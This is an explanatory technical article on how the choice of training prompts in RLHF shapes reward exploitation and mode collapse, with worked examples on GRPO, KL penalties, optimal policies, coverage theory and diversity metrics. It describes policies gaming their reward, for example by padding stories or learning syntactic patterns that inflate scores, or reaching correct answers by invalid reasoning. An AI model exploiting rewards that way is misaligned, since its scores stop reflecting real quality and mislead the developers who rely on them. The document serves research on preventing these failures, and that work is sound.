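# How the choice of starting prompts in RLHF affects reward exploitation and mode collapse

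## What a starting prompt is and what it can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The model answers a large collection of prompts, a scoring model built from human preferences rates the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, and most well-known chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

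RLHF has two familiar failures. In reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, the model's scores rise without its answers getting correspondingly better. In mode collapse, the model keeps giving nearly the same answer when many different ones would be just as good. Research on these failures has mostly dealt with the scoring model or the algorithm, although every answer scored in training starts from a prompt. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) noted in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that few studies had looked at the prompts.

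### One training step

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer requests. Developers produce this model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model that only continues text to imitate example answers. They also need a reward model, which scores responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained on those comparisons to assign a single number to a prompt and response together, with higher numbers for the kinds of responses people chose.

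A starting prompt is all the text the model receives before it responds in a training step. In a chat system, this includes a request, such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper," and a template that marks who is speaking. Often a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, comes before the request. Each training step begins when the training code draws a starting prompt from a set of thousands (InstructGPT's had 31,000). The prompt distribution is this set together with how often the code draws each prompt.

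In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Its words are sampled at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different stories. Suppose the code generates four stories, and the reward model scores them 3, 5, 5 and 7. Each story is a rollout, which is a response (or in some set-ups a whole conversation) that the policy produces and the reward model scores.

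GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then uses the scores to update the policy, comparing each score with the others for the same prompt. The average here is 5, so the best story is two points above it and the worst is two points below. GRPO divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, about 1.4, which gives adjusted scores of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the words of the best story more probable, given this prompt, and the words of the worst story less probable.

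The division can give small differences in score as much weight as large ones. Had the four scores been 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1, the adjusted scores would have been the same, even though differences that small may be noise in the reward model. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts whose responses score alike. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to avoid it.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm and the one used to train InstructGPT, does not use a group. It trains another model to predict, word by word, how well a response will score, and compares each story's score with that prediction. Both algorithms limit how much a single update can change the probability of a word.

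Over thousands of steps, these updates can still move the policy far from its starting point, into text that the reward model scores wrongly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the usual safeguard, the KL penalty. The code keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and compares the two models' probabilities for each word of each rollout. If the reference model gave the name "Elias" a one-in-ten chance at some point in a story and the policy now gives it eight in ten, the penalty for that word is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1, times a weight set by the developer. A high weight keeps the policy near its starting point, but with a low weight the reward model's score dominates.

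The code then draws other prompts and repeats the cycle, and it may return to the lighthouse keeper prompt on a later pass. The prompt will be the same, since developers usually settle the prompt set before training starts. (Some reorder or filter it according to how the current policy is doing, but they still work from a list drawn up in advance.) The stories will differ because the policy changes during training, so the reward model may score a kind of story at the thousandth step that never appeared at the first. In the common set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the reward model learned from comparisons of text that the SFT model wrote. The further the policy drifts, the less that text resembles what the reward model now has to score.

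### Exploitation without collapse, and collapse without exploitation

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which nobody measures during training. For the lighthouse story, the true reward would be something like how much readers enjoy it. In experiments, researchers sometimes replace the human readers with a much larger "gold" reward model so that they can track both rewards. Lambert writes that when a run goes wrong, the two typically rise together for a while, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

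Suppose the reward model overrates long stories. After enough training, the policy answers the lighthouse prompt with stories three times the usual length, padded with repeated descriptions of the sea. Readers find them all tedious, even though one is about a ghost, another is a comedy about a supply boat, and another is a letter from the keeper's daughter. The policy has exploited the reward, but its plots and voices are as varied as they were before training.

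Now suppose that the reward model judges each story exactly as readers would. During training, the policy finds a story that nearly everybody likes, in which a widowed keeper named Elias lights the lamp in a storm and saves a stranger. In a hundred attempts at the prompt, it writes that story every time, with small changes. The policy has collapsed, but it isn't exploiting the reward model, because each copy deserves its score.

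A developer who checks responses one at a time will never notice the problem with Elias. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about the standard measurements in RLHF. Reward improves, the KL figure settles and every output scores well, so only a comparison between outputs would reveal the loss of variety. Collapse can also happen when the reward has no flaw. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses a setting in which the reward correctly marks every right answer, and shows that training still gives the largest boosts to right answers that were already probable under the starting model.

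Reward exploitation and mode collapse often occur together, partly because a trick that earns reward on every prompt also makes the responses more alike. Shen and colleagues saw both in their runs and treated them as separate obstacles. Performance in mathematics, creative tasks and instruction following rose and then fell as the policy learned syntactic patterns that inflated the reward. The entropy of the responses, a measure of how unpredictable their wording is, declined continuously. They wrote that repeated rounds of RLHF can reduce the exploitation, but that the loss of diversity then critically limits further progress.

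### Three choices about the prompt

The most obvious thing a developer can change is the mix of prompts. If a tenth of the sampled prompts ask for fiction, the reward model's flaws in judging fiction can shape the policy through that tenth of training. If the set contains no requests for fiction, the policy's stories can change only through spillover from other prompts. Training also computes the KL penalty only on rollouts from the sampled prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly measure drift on requests that the set leaves out.

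It is hard to say how far spillover reaches. Lambert and his collaborators trained a model called Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts only, and its abilities held up across a broad set of tests. Lambert takes this as a sign that such training can work "surgically", around the prompts in use. But this is one model, and ability tests would not show whether its stories had become more alike.

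Choosing starting prompts also includes choosing how often to use each one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys schedules that move from easy problems to hard ones, and others that use extra computation on problems where the policy rarely succeeds.

A developer can also change the words around the request. "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper in under 300 words" is a different starting prompt. So is the original request with a system prompt that describes the reader as a child, or with the label "rough draft" in front. Everything the policy learns is a probability given the starting prompt. Behaviour that earns reward under one instruction may therefore appear only with that instruction, or also without it, and the training step itself does not determine which. One method in the survey, LCPO, relies on behaviour staying tied to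 the instruction. It writes a target length into the prompt and combines a reward for correct answers with a penalty based on length, so that the policy learns to keep to the length the prompt specifies.

The remaining choice is where the response begins. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. The developer can supply the start of the response, called a prefix, and the policy continues from there. For example, the developer could follow the lighthouse prompt with the prefix "The lamp had been dark for three nights when the keeper's daughter rowed out". This prefix makes the story of Elias and the stranger much less likely. It also means that the policy doesn't write its own opening in that rollout, so the reward can't act on one.

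Most of the prefix methods that Yang and colleagues list come from work on reasoning problems. R³ starts the policy near the end of a worked solution and moves the starting point backwards during training, so that the policy learns the last steps before it has to generate the whole solution. FR3E finds the positions in a response where the policy's uncertainty about the next token is highest, and starts new rollouts there to explore other continuations.

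### When a program gives the reward

Several experiments relevant to the choice of prompts use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the response instead of a reward model. For example, the program may compare a final number with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or run code against tests. The rest of the training loop is much the same, including the use of PPO or GRPO. No such program exists for the lighthouse story, so results from RLVR may not carry over to it.

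A reward checked by a program is harder to exploit than a reward model's score. Shen and colleagues used both and found programs the most resistant to exploitation, followed by reward models that could consult a correct answer, then reward models that had only the SFT model's best attempt for comparison. Programs can still be exploited, since a response can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning and receive full reward. But a prompt set that causes no trouble under RLVR could well lead to exploitation when a reward model does the scoring.

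RLVR also usually scores a response as simply right or wrong. If every response to a problem is right, or every one is wrong, the scores are identical and GRPO gets no learning signal from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore sample perhaps 16 answers to each problem beforehand and keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A reward model, by contrast, seldom gives four stories identical scores, so nearly every story prompt changes the policy, whether or not the differences in score are meaningful.

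Variety is harder to compare between RLVR and ordinary RLHF. RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, and many developers drop the KL penalty, partly because a checked reward is harder to over-optimise. Both practices probably make collapse worse than in ordinary RLHF. But giving the same answer every time is a defect for a story prompt and not for a sum, which has one right answer and where only the method of reaching it can usefully vary.

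### Causes other than the prompts

A bad result after RLHF does not by itself show that the prompts were at fault, because the same prompts can produce a good result when the reward is processed differently. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO on one fixed dataset and varied how they processed the reward. With the raw score, the proxy reward kept rising while the policy got worse, and its length-adjusted win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.1 per cent. When they subtracted the score of a reference response and passed the difference through a function that levels off, the win rate was 70.8 per cent. The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than a human, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the judge. In further tests on a different dataset, reshaping the reward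 made less difference under GRPO than under PPO, so the algorithm matters as well.

Mode collapse has its own possible causes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective with its KL penalty, and finds that this policy exaggerates majority preferences. If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two stories, and the reference model finds both equally likely, then with a penalty weight of 0.1 the ideal policy writes the preferred story about 98 per cent of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more broadly attributes collapse to maximising the average score itself, which would explain why collapse persists even under careful tuning. Either mechanism could cause collapse on the lighthouse prompt, whatever other prompts were in the set.

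Diversity may also be lost before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model), then RLVR. The "Instruct" line still had some diversity before RLVR, which then removed an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems. The "Think" line's diversity had already reached its lowest point before RLVR, which raised it on most tasks. The paper suggests that the breadth of the SFT data explains part of the difference. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

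When a trained model exploits its reward or collapses, the prompts, the reward, the algorithm and the earlier fine-tuning may each have contributed. To isolate the effect of the prompts, an experiment would have to change them and keep everything else fixed.

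## What theory predicts about the choice of prompts

In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, the best policy is the same for every prompt distribution that gives each prompt some chance of appearing. The proof assumes that the policy can change its answer to one prompt without changing any other answer, and that training continues until the policy can't improve further. Language models meet neither condition, so the useful theory concerns what happens when these conditions don't hold.

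### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of this objective, which is equivalent to

J(π) = Σ_x D(x) · [ Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here x is a starting prompt, D(x) is how often training draws it, and y is a response. The policy gives y with probability π(y|x), r(x, y) is the score of y, and β is the weight on the penalty. For each prompt, the KL term is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, where π_ref is the reference model. Summing the word-by-word penalties across a response gives the same logarithm.

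For any one prompt, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the score. This gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Substituting it into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves, for prompt x,

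β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy cannot affect the first part. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the policy does best by matching π* exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity in general form.

Over the whole prompt set, D(x) multiplies each prompt's expression. If the policy can set its answer to each prompt separately, it can bring all the divergences to zero at once, so the multipliers don't change the best policy. A set of 90% fiction and 10% code prompts then has the same best policy as a set of 10% fiction and 90% code.

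Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, relied on a general version of this fact, that an optimal policy is best from every starting distribution at once. They warned, however, that the best policy within a restricted class may do well from one starting distribution and badly from another.

The choice of prompts must therefore affect the policy in other ways. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. Training may also stop early, when the answers to frequent prompts have changed the most. If D(x) is zero for a prompt, training never draws it and the objective doesn't constrain the answer. A reward model may also be wrong about only some prompts, so the prompt set determines which of its errors the policy can learn to exploit.

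### A small reward error on one prompt

A reward error can cause collapse even if training uses a single prompt. Suppose that the policy has only two stories to choose from for the lighthouse prompt, the one about Elias and one about a ghost. They are equally good, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, but the reward model scores Elias 0.1 too high. Dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels Z(x):

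π*(Elias)/π*(ghost) = [π_ref(Elias)/π_ref(ghost)] · exp(0.1/β)

With β = 0.05, the exponential is e², or about 7.4, and the best policy writes the Elias story 88 per cent of the time and the ghost story 12 per cent. With β = 0.01, the exponential is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the policy almost never writes the ghost story. With β = 1, the same error gives a split of about 52 to 48.

This is reward exploitation as well as collapse, because the extra 0.1 for Elias doesn't reflect what readers prefer. But the split would be the same if it did. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings the objective itself specifies a policy with little variety, so even an algorithm that optimises it perfectly will collapse.

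Lowering β doesn't change the balance between two good answers that score the same, since the exponential is then 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio. If the reference model wrote Elias nine times as often as the ghost story, the optimal policy would too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely writes. At β = 0.05, the ghost story would need an extra reward of 0.05 × ln 9, or about 0.11, to become as likely as Elias.

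The calculation also works for whole families of responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies it to problem-solving strategies in RLVR and derives a lower bound on how often the optimal policy uses the best one. Suppose the reference model uses one strategy 5 per cent of the time, and that strategy scores at least 0.1 more than any other. The bound implies that the optimal policy uses it at least 28 per cent of the time when β is 0.05, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when β is 0.01.

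*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. But at β = 0.01 the ghost story's probability is only about 1 in 22,000, so a user who asked for a hundred stories would almost certainly never see it.

Other researchers attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π*), heavily penalises the policy for producing responses that π* makes very rare, but penalises it much less for leaving out responses that π* makes common. The forward direction, KL(π* ‖ π), heavily penalises those omissions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) identifies the reverse direction as the cause. Because the forward direction is intractable, its method gives each response in a GRPO group a target share that rises with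 its reward, and adds a term that pulls the policy towards those shares.

The direction of the divergence cannot explain the lighthouse example. A policy that matches π* exactly has zero divergence in both directions, and π* itself is split 88 to 12. GX-Chen and colleagues find that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. The direction can matter when the policy cannot match its target, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits its claim about collapse to such misspecification. A language model probably falls short of many targets, since it has to fit thousands of prompts with one set of parameters.

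### Collapse without a reward error

Without a KL penalty, a model may stop producing one of two stories even if their scores are identical. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that giving all the probability to one of several top-scoring answers is optimal in that case. An even split is also optimal, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes.

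*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this path leads to collapse. It reduces a response to a single choice among a fixed list of outcomes and follows exact gradient ascent in infinitely small steps. For any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

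Suppose the policy writes the Elias story 50 per cent of the time, the ghost story 30 per cent and a dull story 20 per cent. The two good stories earn a reward of 1 and the dull one earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good stories have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each advantage by the story's probability gives 0.10 for the Elias story and 0.06 for the ghost story. The Elias story's lead grows because it was already more common, and its larger probability then makes the next update more lopsided.

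The paper claims that this happens even when rewards are equal, but its equation requires at least one worse outcome. Without the dull story, both advantages would be zero and neither probability would change. The drift also slows as the dull story becomes rare. A KL penalty counters the drift by penalizing Elias more as its probability rises above the reference, and at the optimum the probabilities of two equally rewarded stories return to their ratio in the reference model. The paper treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Its argument therefore applies best to runs with a weak penalty or none, which are common in RLVR.

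Its proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. In GRPO, the code estimates that probability from the group of rollouts. If six of eight rollouts are about Elias and two are about the ghost, all with a reward of 1, ordinary GRPO treats them the same. After scaling, each Elias story gets a reward of 1/0.75, or about 1.3, and each ghost story gets 1/0.25, or 4, so the update favours the ghost stories.

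The scaled objective has a balance point at which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered them all. The correction reduced the distance from the proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

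For stories, making probability proportional to reward could be a poor goal. If two excellent stories each had a reward of 1 and a hundred dull ones each had a reward of 0.1, the policy would write a dull story 83 per cent of the time. The developer would also need a rule for when two differently worded stories count as the same outcome.

### Reward errors and score spreads across prompts

Some reward errors do no harm. If a reward model scores every lighthouse story two points too high, the differences between the stories' scores stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. GRPO also removes such a shift when it subtracts the group's average reward.

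Reward errors are harmful when they change the gap in reward between responses to the same prompt. If the policy could set its answer to each prompt separately, the 0.1 error in favour of Elias would distort only the lighthouse answer. A prompt set with many such errors would give a worse policy than one with few, but the frequency of each prompt still wouldn't change the optimal policy.

A developer normally uses one value of β for all prompts. Since the optimum depends on the gaps between scores divided by β, a prompt with widely spread scores gets a more concentrated distribution of answers than a prompt with closely bunched ones. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, that the spread of scores should depend on the prompt. For example, a question about the capital of New Zealand has right and wrong answers, so its scores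 should be near the top and bottom of the scale, while scores for a story about a best friend should be spread across the whole scale.

They showed that training on rankings can give both prompts the same spread of scores, which they called reward collapse. In their set-up, people rank several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores each response between 0 and 1. Training applies a fixed function to the difference in score between the better and worse response in each pair, and maximises the total. The ranking records which response is better but not by how much. If the network is flexible enough to fit every prompt exactly, it solves the same problem each time, placing n ordered points between 0 and 1, and so produces the same list of scores for every prompt.

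To test this, they used response length as the true reward. They shortened answers from a question-answering dataset to make eight responses per prompt. The lengths were spread almost evenly from 10 to 80 words for open-ended prompts and clustered around 30 and 60 words for concrete prompts. A phrase in each prompt identified its type. A reward model trained on 8,192 questions gradually gave the two types the same distribution of scores. When the function depended on the type of prompt, the distributions separated on the training questions and 16 test questions.

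The experiment covered only the reward model, and it used far more responses per prompt than most public preference datasets, which Song and colleagues note usually have one pair per prompt. Stopping reward-model training early can also avoid the problem, but they caution that the model may then neglect other useful features.

Their recommended spread of scores for open-ended prompts would not prevent mode collapse either. If eight stories are equally likely under the reference model and their scores run evenly from 0 to 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 writes the top story 94 per cent of the time. If four stories scored 1 and four scored 0, it would write each of the top four about a quarter of the time. If the scores were spread evenly over a tenth of the scale, the top story's share would fall to 28 per cent. To keep the stories varied, a developer would need small gaps between the scores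 of the good ones.

GRPO can undo such an adjustment, because its division by the standard deviation removes the difference between bunched and spread scores.

### How a habit reaches other prompts

Shared parameters allow training on one prompt to change the answer to another. Let prompt A be the lighthouse request and prompt B a request for a story about a baker. The policy has a habit of naming the main character Elias. The logit (log-odds) of this habit is s + a on prompt A and s + b on prompt B. The parameter s affects both prompts, while a and b each affect only one. Training samples only prompt A, where the reward model favours the habit.

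Gradient ascent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. Since s and a have the same effect on A's logit, they change by the same amount. If each rises by 0.1, A's logit rises by 0.2 and B's rises by half as much, 0.1.

The effect on probabilities can be large. Suppose the habit starts with a logit of −2 on both prompts, a probability of 12 per cent. Training raises A's logit to +2, or 88 per cent. B's logit rises to 0, so half the stories about bakers now have a main character called Elias, even though training never sampled that prompt. The KL penalty did not directly prevent this because it applied only to A.

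B moves half as far as A only when s and a count equally in the logits. If s counts twice as much as a or b, B moves four-fifths as far as A. If it counts half as much, B moves one-fifth as far. Nobody can measure these weights in a network with billions of parameters, so the example can't predict how far a particular habit will spread, but it does show that the answer to a prompt can change even when that prompt is left out of training.

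Including B in training can confine the habit to A. Suppose the habit starts at 50 per cent on both prompts, earns a reward on A and an equal penalty on B, and training draws the two prompts equally often. The two pushes on s cancel, while a rises and b falls, so the policy learns to use the name only in lighthouse stories. If B makes up only a tenth of the draws, the push from A dominates at first, and the habit grows on B despite the penalty until A's gradient has shrunk enough for B's to reverse the trend. A developer who stopped training early would have a policy with the habit on B, even though the reward penalizes it there.

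In these examples the policy could eventually give each prompt its own best answer, because a and b can change. Without them, the prompt mix would affect even the final policy. Suppose both prompts must share one probability of using the name, which is 50 per cent under the reference model. Using the name raises the reward by 0.1 on A and lowers it by 0.1 on B, and β is 0.05. With separate probabilities, the policy would use the name 88 per cent of the time on A and 12 per cent on B. With a shared probability, it would use the name 50 per cent of the time on both if the prompts are equally common, and 83 per cent if A makes up nine-tenths of the set. Kakade and Langford warned about this kind of restricted class.

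### Unfinished training and prompts with no gradient

Even if prompts shared no parameters, the mix would affect a run that stopped early. A prompt sampled nine times as often as another gets about nine times as many updates, so the policy's answer to it moves further towards its optimum. If the reward model is wrong about that prompt, the policy has also had more opportunity to exploit the error.

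Counting draws can be misleading under GRPO, however, because a group of responses with identical scores produces no reward gradient, though the KL penalty may still change the policy.

In RLVR, these ties depend on how often the policy solves the problem. With a success rate of p and eight independent rollouts, the chance of a mix of right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99 per cent for a problem the policy solves half the time, 34 per cent at a success rate of 95 per cent, and 8 per cent at 99 per cent. The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 1 per cent also gives 8 per cent. If training draws two problems equally often, one with a 50 per cent success rate and one with 95 per cent, about three-quarters of the groups with a reward gradient come from the harder problem.

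The effective prompt distribution therefore shifts during training, even if the code draws from the same list throughout. A problem contributes fewer updates as the policy masters it, while a nearly impossible problem contributes more once the policy begins to solve it. Filtering prompts by the starting model's success rate controls this mix only at the beginning of training.

A small or zero gradient is not enough to tell whether a policy is nearly optimal or rarely reaches the states that lead to reward, because either can cause it. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) make this point about reinforcement learning in general in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. A policy that never reaches a rewarded state has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad the policy is.

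A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score until the policy collapses. If the policy writes the same story eight times, the scores are identical and the reward gradient disappears, so the reward does not push the policy to produce the missing stories again.

### Results on starting states

Researchers in classical reinforcement learning have studied a similar question about where an agent should start when it practises. In their theory, an agent moves between states by taking actions. For a language model, Yang and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token.

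Kakade and Langford showed that learning can be extremely slow when training starts from the states that matter in use. In one example, the agent has to cross a line of 50 states to reach a goal, and two of its three actions lead backwards. Choosing at random, it would need about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then its samples provide no useful gradient. In another example, there are only two states, and the agent initially spends 20 per cent of its time in the first. As it learns to collect reward in the second, its share of time in the first falls as low as one in ten million, and learning stalls. A policy that increasingly opens its stories with Elias could similarly get little practice at continuing a ghost story.

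Their solution was a restart distribution, which places the agent in a wider range of states during training. For a language model, this can mean drawing a wider range of prompts or starting from prefixes. The distribution mismatch coefficient measures how well the training starts cover the states that matter. Agarwal and colleagues define it, for an optimal policy, as

max_s d(s)/μ(s)

Here μ(s) is the probability that training starts in state s, and d(s) is the share of time an optimal policy spends in s when it begins from the starting distribution of interest, with later steps counting for less. The coefficient is the largest value of d(s)/μ(s) across all states.

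If each response counts as a single action, prompts are the only states, and the coefficient is easy to calculate. Suppose fiction makes up 10% of users' requests but 1% of training prompts, a ratio of 10. If no other ratio is larger and the policy's reward averages 0.02 below the best possible on the training prompts, it averages at most 0.2 below the best possible on users' requests. If the training set has no fiction at all, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

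With longer sequences of actions, Kakade and Langford's bound is the coefficient times the largest average improvement still available on the training distribution, divided by (1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. For one simple form of gradient ascent, Agarwal and colleagues found that the number of steps needed for a guarantee grows with the square of the coefficient, so raising the coefficient from 1 to 10 multiplies the number by 100. This dependence is partly due to the algorithm, because their guarantee for natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to cancel the effect of how often the agent visits a state, does not contain the coefficient.

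Several assumptions behind these results do not hold for language models. The guarantees about the number of steps assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state, but language models share parameters across states and estimate gradients from a few rollouts. The bound for simple gradient ascent also grows with the number of states, which is enormous because every possible partial response is a separate state. Yang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, which makes the division by (1 − γ)² a division by zero.

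Ordinary RLHF also has a coverage problem. It starts every rollout with an empty response, so μ(s) is zero for every partly written story and the coverage coefficient is infinite, even if the set includes every prompt. A tighter version of the bound counts the states the policy reaches by itself, but this ratio can still be enormous. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* avoids partial responses by treating the problem as a contextual bandit, in which the policy makes a single choice for each prompt. It notes that earlier analyses of KL-regularised training either reduced to the traditional RL setting or relied on strong coverage assumptions.

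Kakade and Langford considered it a strong assumption that an agent could restart from a chosen state, but a developer can easily put a language model in any state by supplying the text.

Broad coverage helps the policy maximise whatever reward the developer supplies. If the reward model overrates padded stories, prompts for more kinds of fiction bring the policy closer to padding all of them. These results also give no reason to preserve variety, because an optimal policy can give one fixed response to each prompt. Writing the Elias story every time would be optimal if no other story scored higher.

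## Measuring diversity and exploitation across prompts

Researchers have to measure both collapse and exploitation to find out whether a set of training prompts causes either. Each has several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same model. An average over many prompts can also hide a failure that affects only a few of them.

### Variety within a prompt and between prompts

Per-prompt diversity is how much repeated responses to the same prompt differ. Across-prompt diversity is how much responses to different prompts differ from one another. Suppose two policies write many stories for each of three prompts, with these plots:

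| Story about | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper | Always a storm rescue | A storm rescue, a ghost or a lost letter, equally often |
| A baker | Always a stolen recipe | A storm rescue, a ghost or a lost letter, equally often |
| A taxi driver | Always a wrong passenger | A storm rescue, a ghost or a lost letter, equally often |
| Chance that two stories for one prompt differ in plot | 0 | 2/3 |
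| Chance that stories for two different prompts differ in plot | 1 | 2/3 |

Policy A has no per-prompt diversity but the highest possible across-prompt diversity. A user who asks for a second lighthouse story gets the first one again. Policy B produces varied plots, but they don't depend on the prompt. On this measure, its across-prompt diversity can't be lower than its per-prompt diversity, because if the stories for each prompt vary, a set with one story from each prompt varies too. When the two figures are equal, the prompt makes no difference to the plot.

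Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, turned both ideas into calculations. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 test prompts. If D is any measure that takes a set of texts and returns a number, and O_i is the set of responses to prompt i, then

per-prompt diversity = (1/500) · Σ_i D(O_i)

across-prompt diversity = D(the first response from each O_i)

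The across-prompt diversity score depends on the test prompts as well as the policy. A policy that repeated each prompt back would look diverse on a test set of poem requests, tax questions and coding tasks, but uniform on 500 requests for lighthouse stories. So if two studies report scores of 0.8 and 0.5 on different test prompts, their policies may be equally varied. Scores are comparable only if the policies answer the same prompts, with the same number of responses and the same sampling settings. An experiment that varies the training prompts should therefore test every policy on the same fixed set of prompts.

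Per-prompt diversity also varies with the task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the base model (before any fine-tuning) scored 0.54 on story prompts and 0.17 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on one diversity scale where 0 means identical responses.

### What each diversity measure counts

Token entropy requires the least extra computation of any diversity measure, since training already computes the necessary probabilities. At each position in a response, the policy gives every possible next token a probability p, and the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is zero if the policy is certain of the next token and about 0.69 if the probability is split equally between two tokens. Researchers usually average it over all positions.

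Entropy does not distinguish between choices of wording and choices of content. A policy that varies between "sea" and "ocean" in each sentence gets a higher score, though the story stays the same. Entropy can also make a policy look less diverse than it is. If a policy picks one of ten equally likely plots with its first word and then writes a fixed 300-token story, that choice has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3, so the average per token is below 0.01, which looks like total collapse. The falling entropy that Shen and colleagues saw in their runs is therefore evidence of more predictable wording, and only indirectly of fewer ideas.

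Other measures compare finished responses. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number. Longer responses repeat more common words and so score lower. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

EAD = U / [V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)]

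Here U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Kirk and colleagues average the score over n from 1 to 5.

EAD's correction assumes that all n-grams are equally likely, but real text uses some words, such as "the", far more than others. Suppose the vocabulary size V is 50,000, and 1,000 tokens of text contain 400 different ones while 10,000 tokens contain 1,800. The plain ratio of different tokens to total tokens falls from 0.40 to 0.18, and EAD falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so most of the length effect remains. EAD also gives a high score to one story retold in different words.

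Embedding distance is less sensitive to rewording. The network Sentence-BERT (SBERT) converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. It is 0 for identical responses and close to 1 for unrelated ones.

Average pairwise dissimilarity can be higher for two repeated texts than for ten different ones. If ten responses consist of two unrelated texts, each repeated five times, 25 of the 45 pairs are unrelated and the score is 0.56. Ten different stories with a pairwise similarity of 0.5 score only 0.50.

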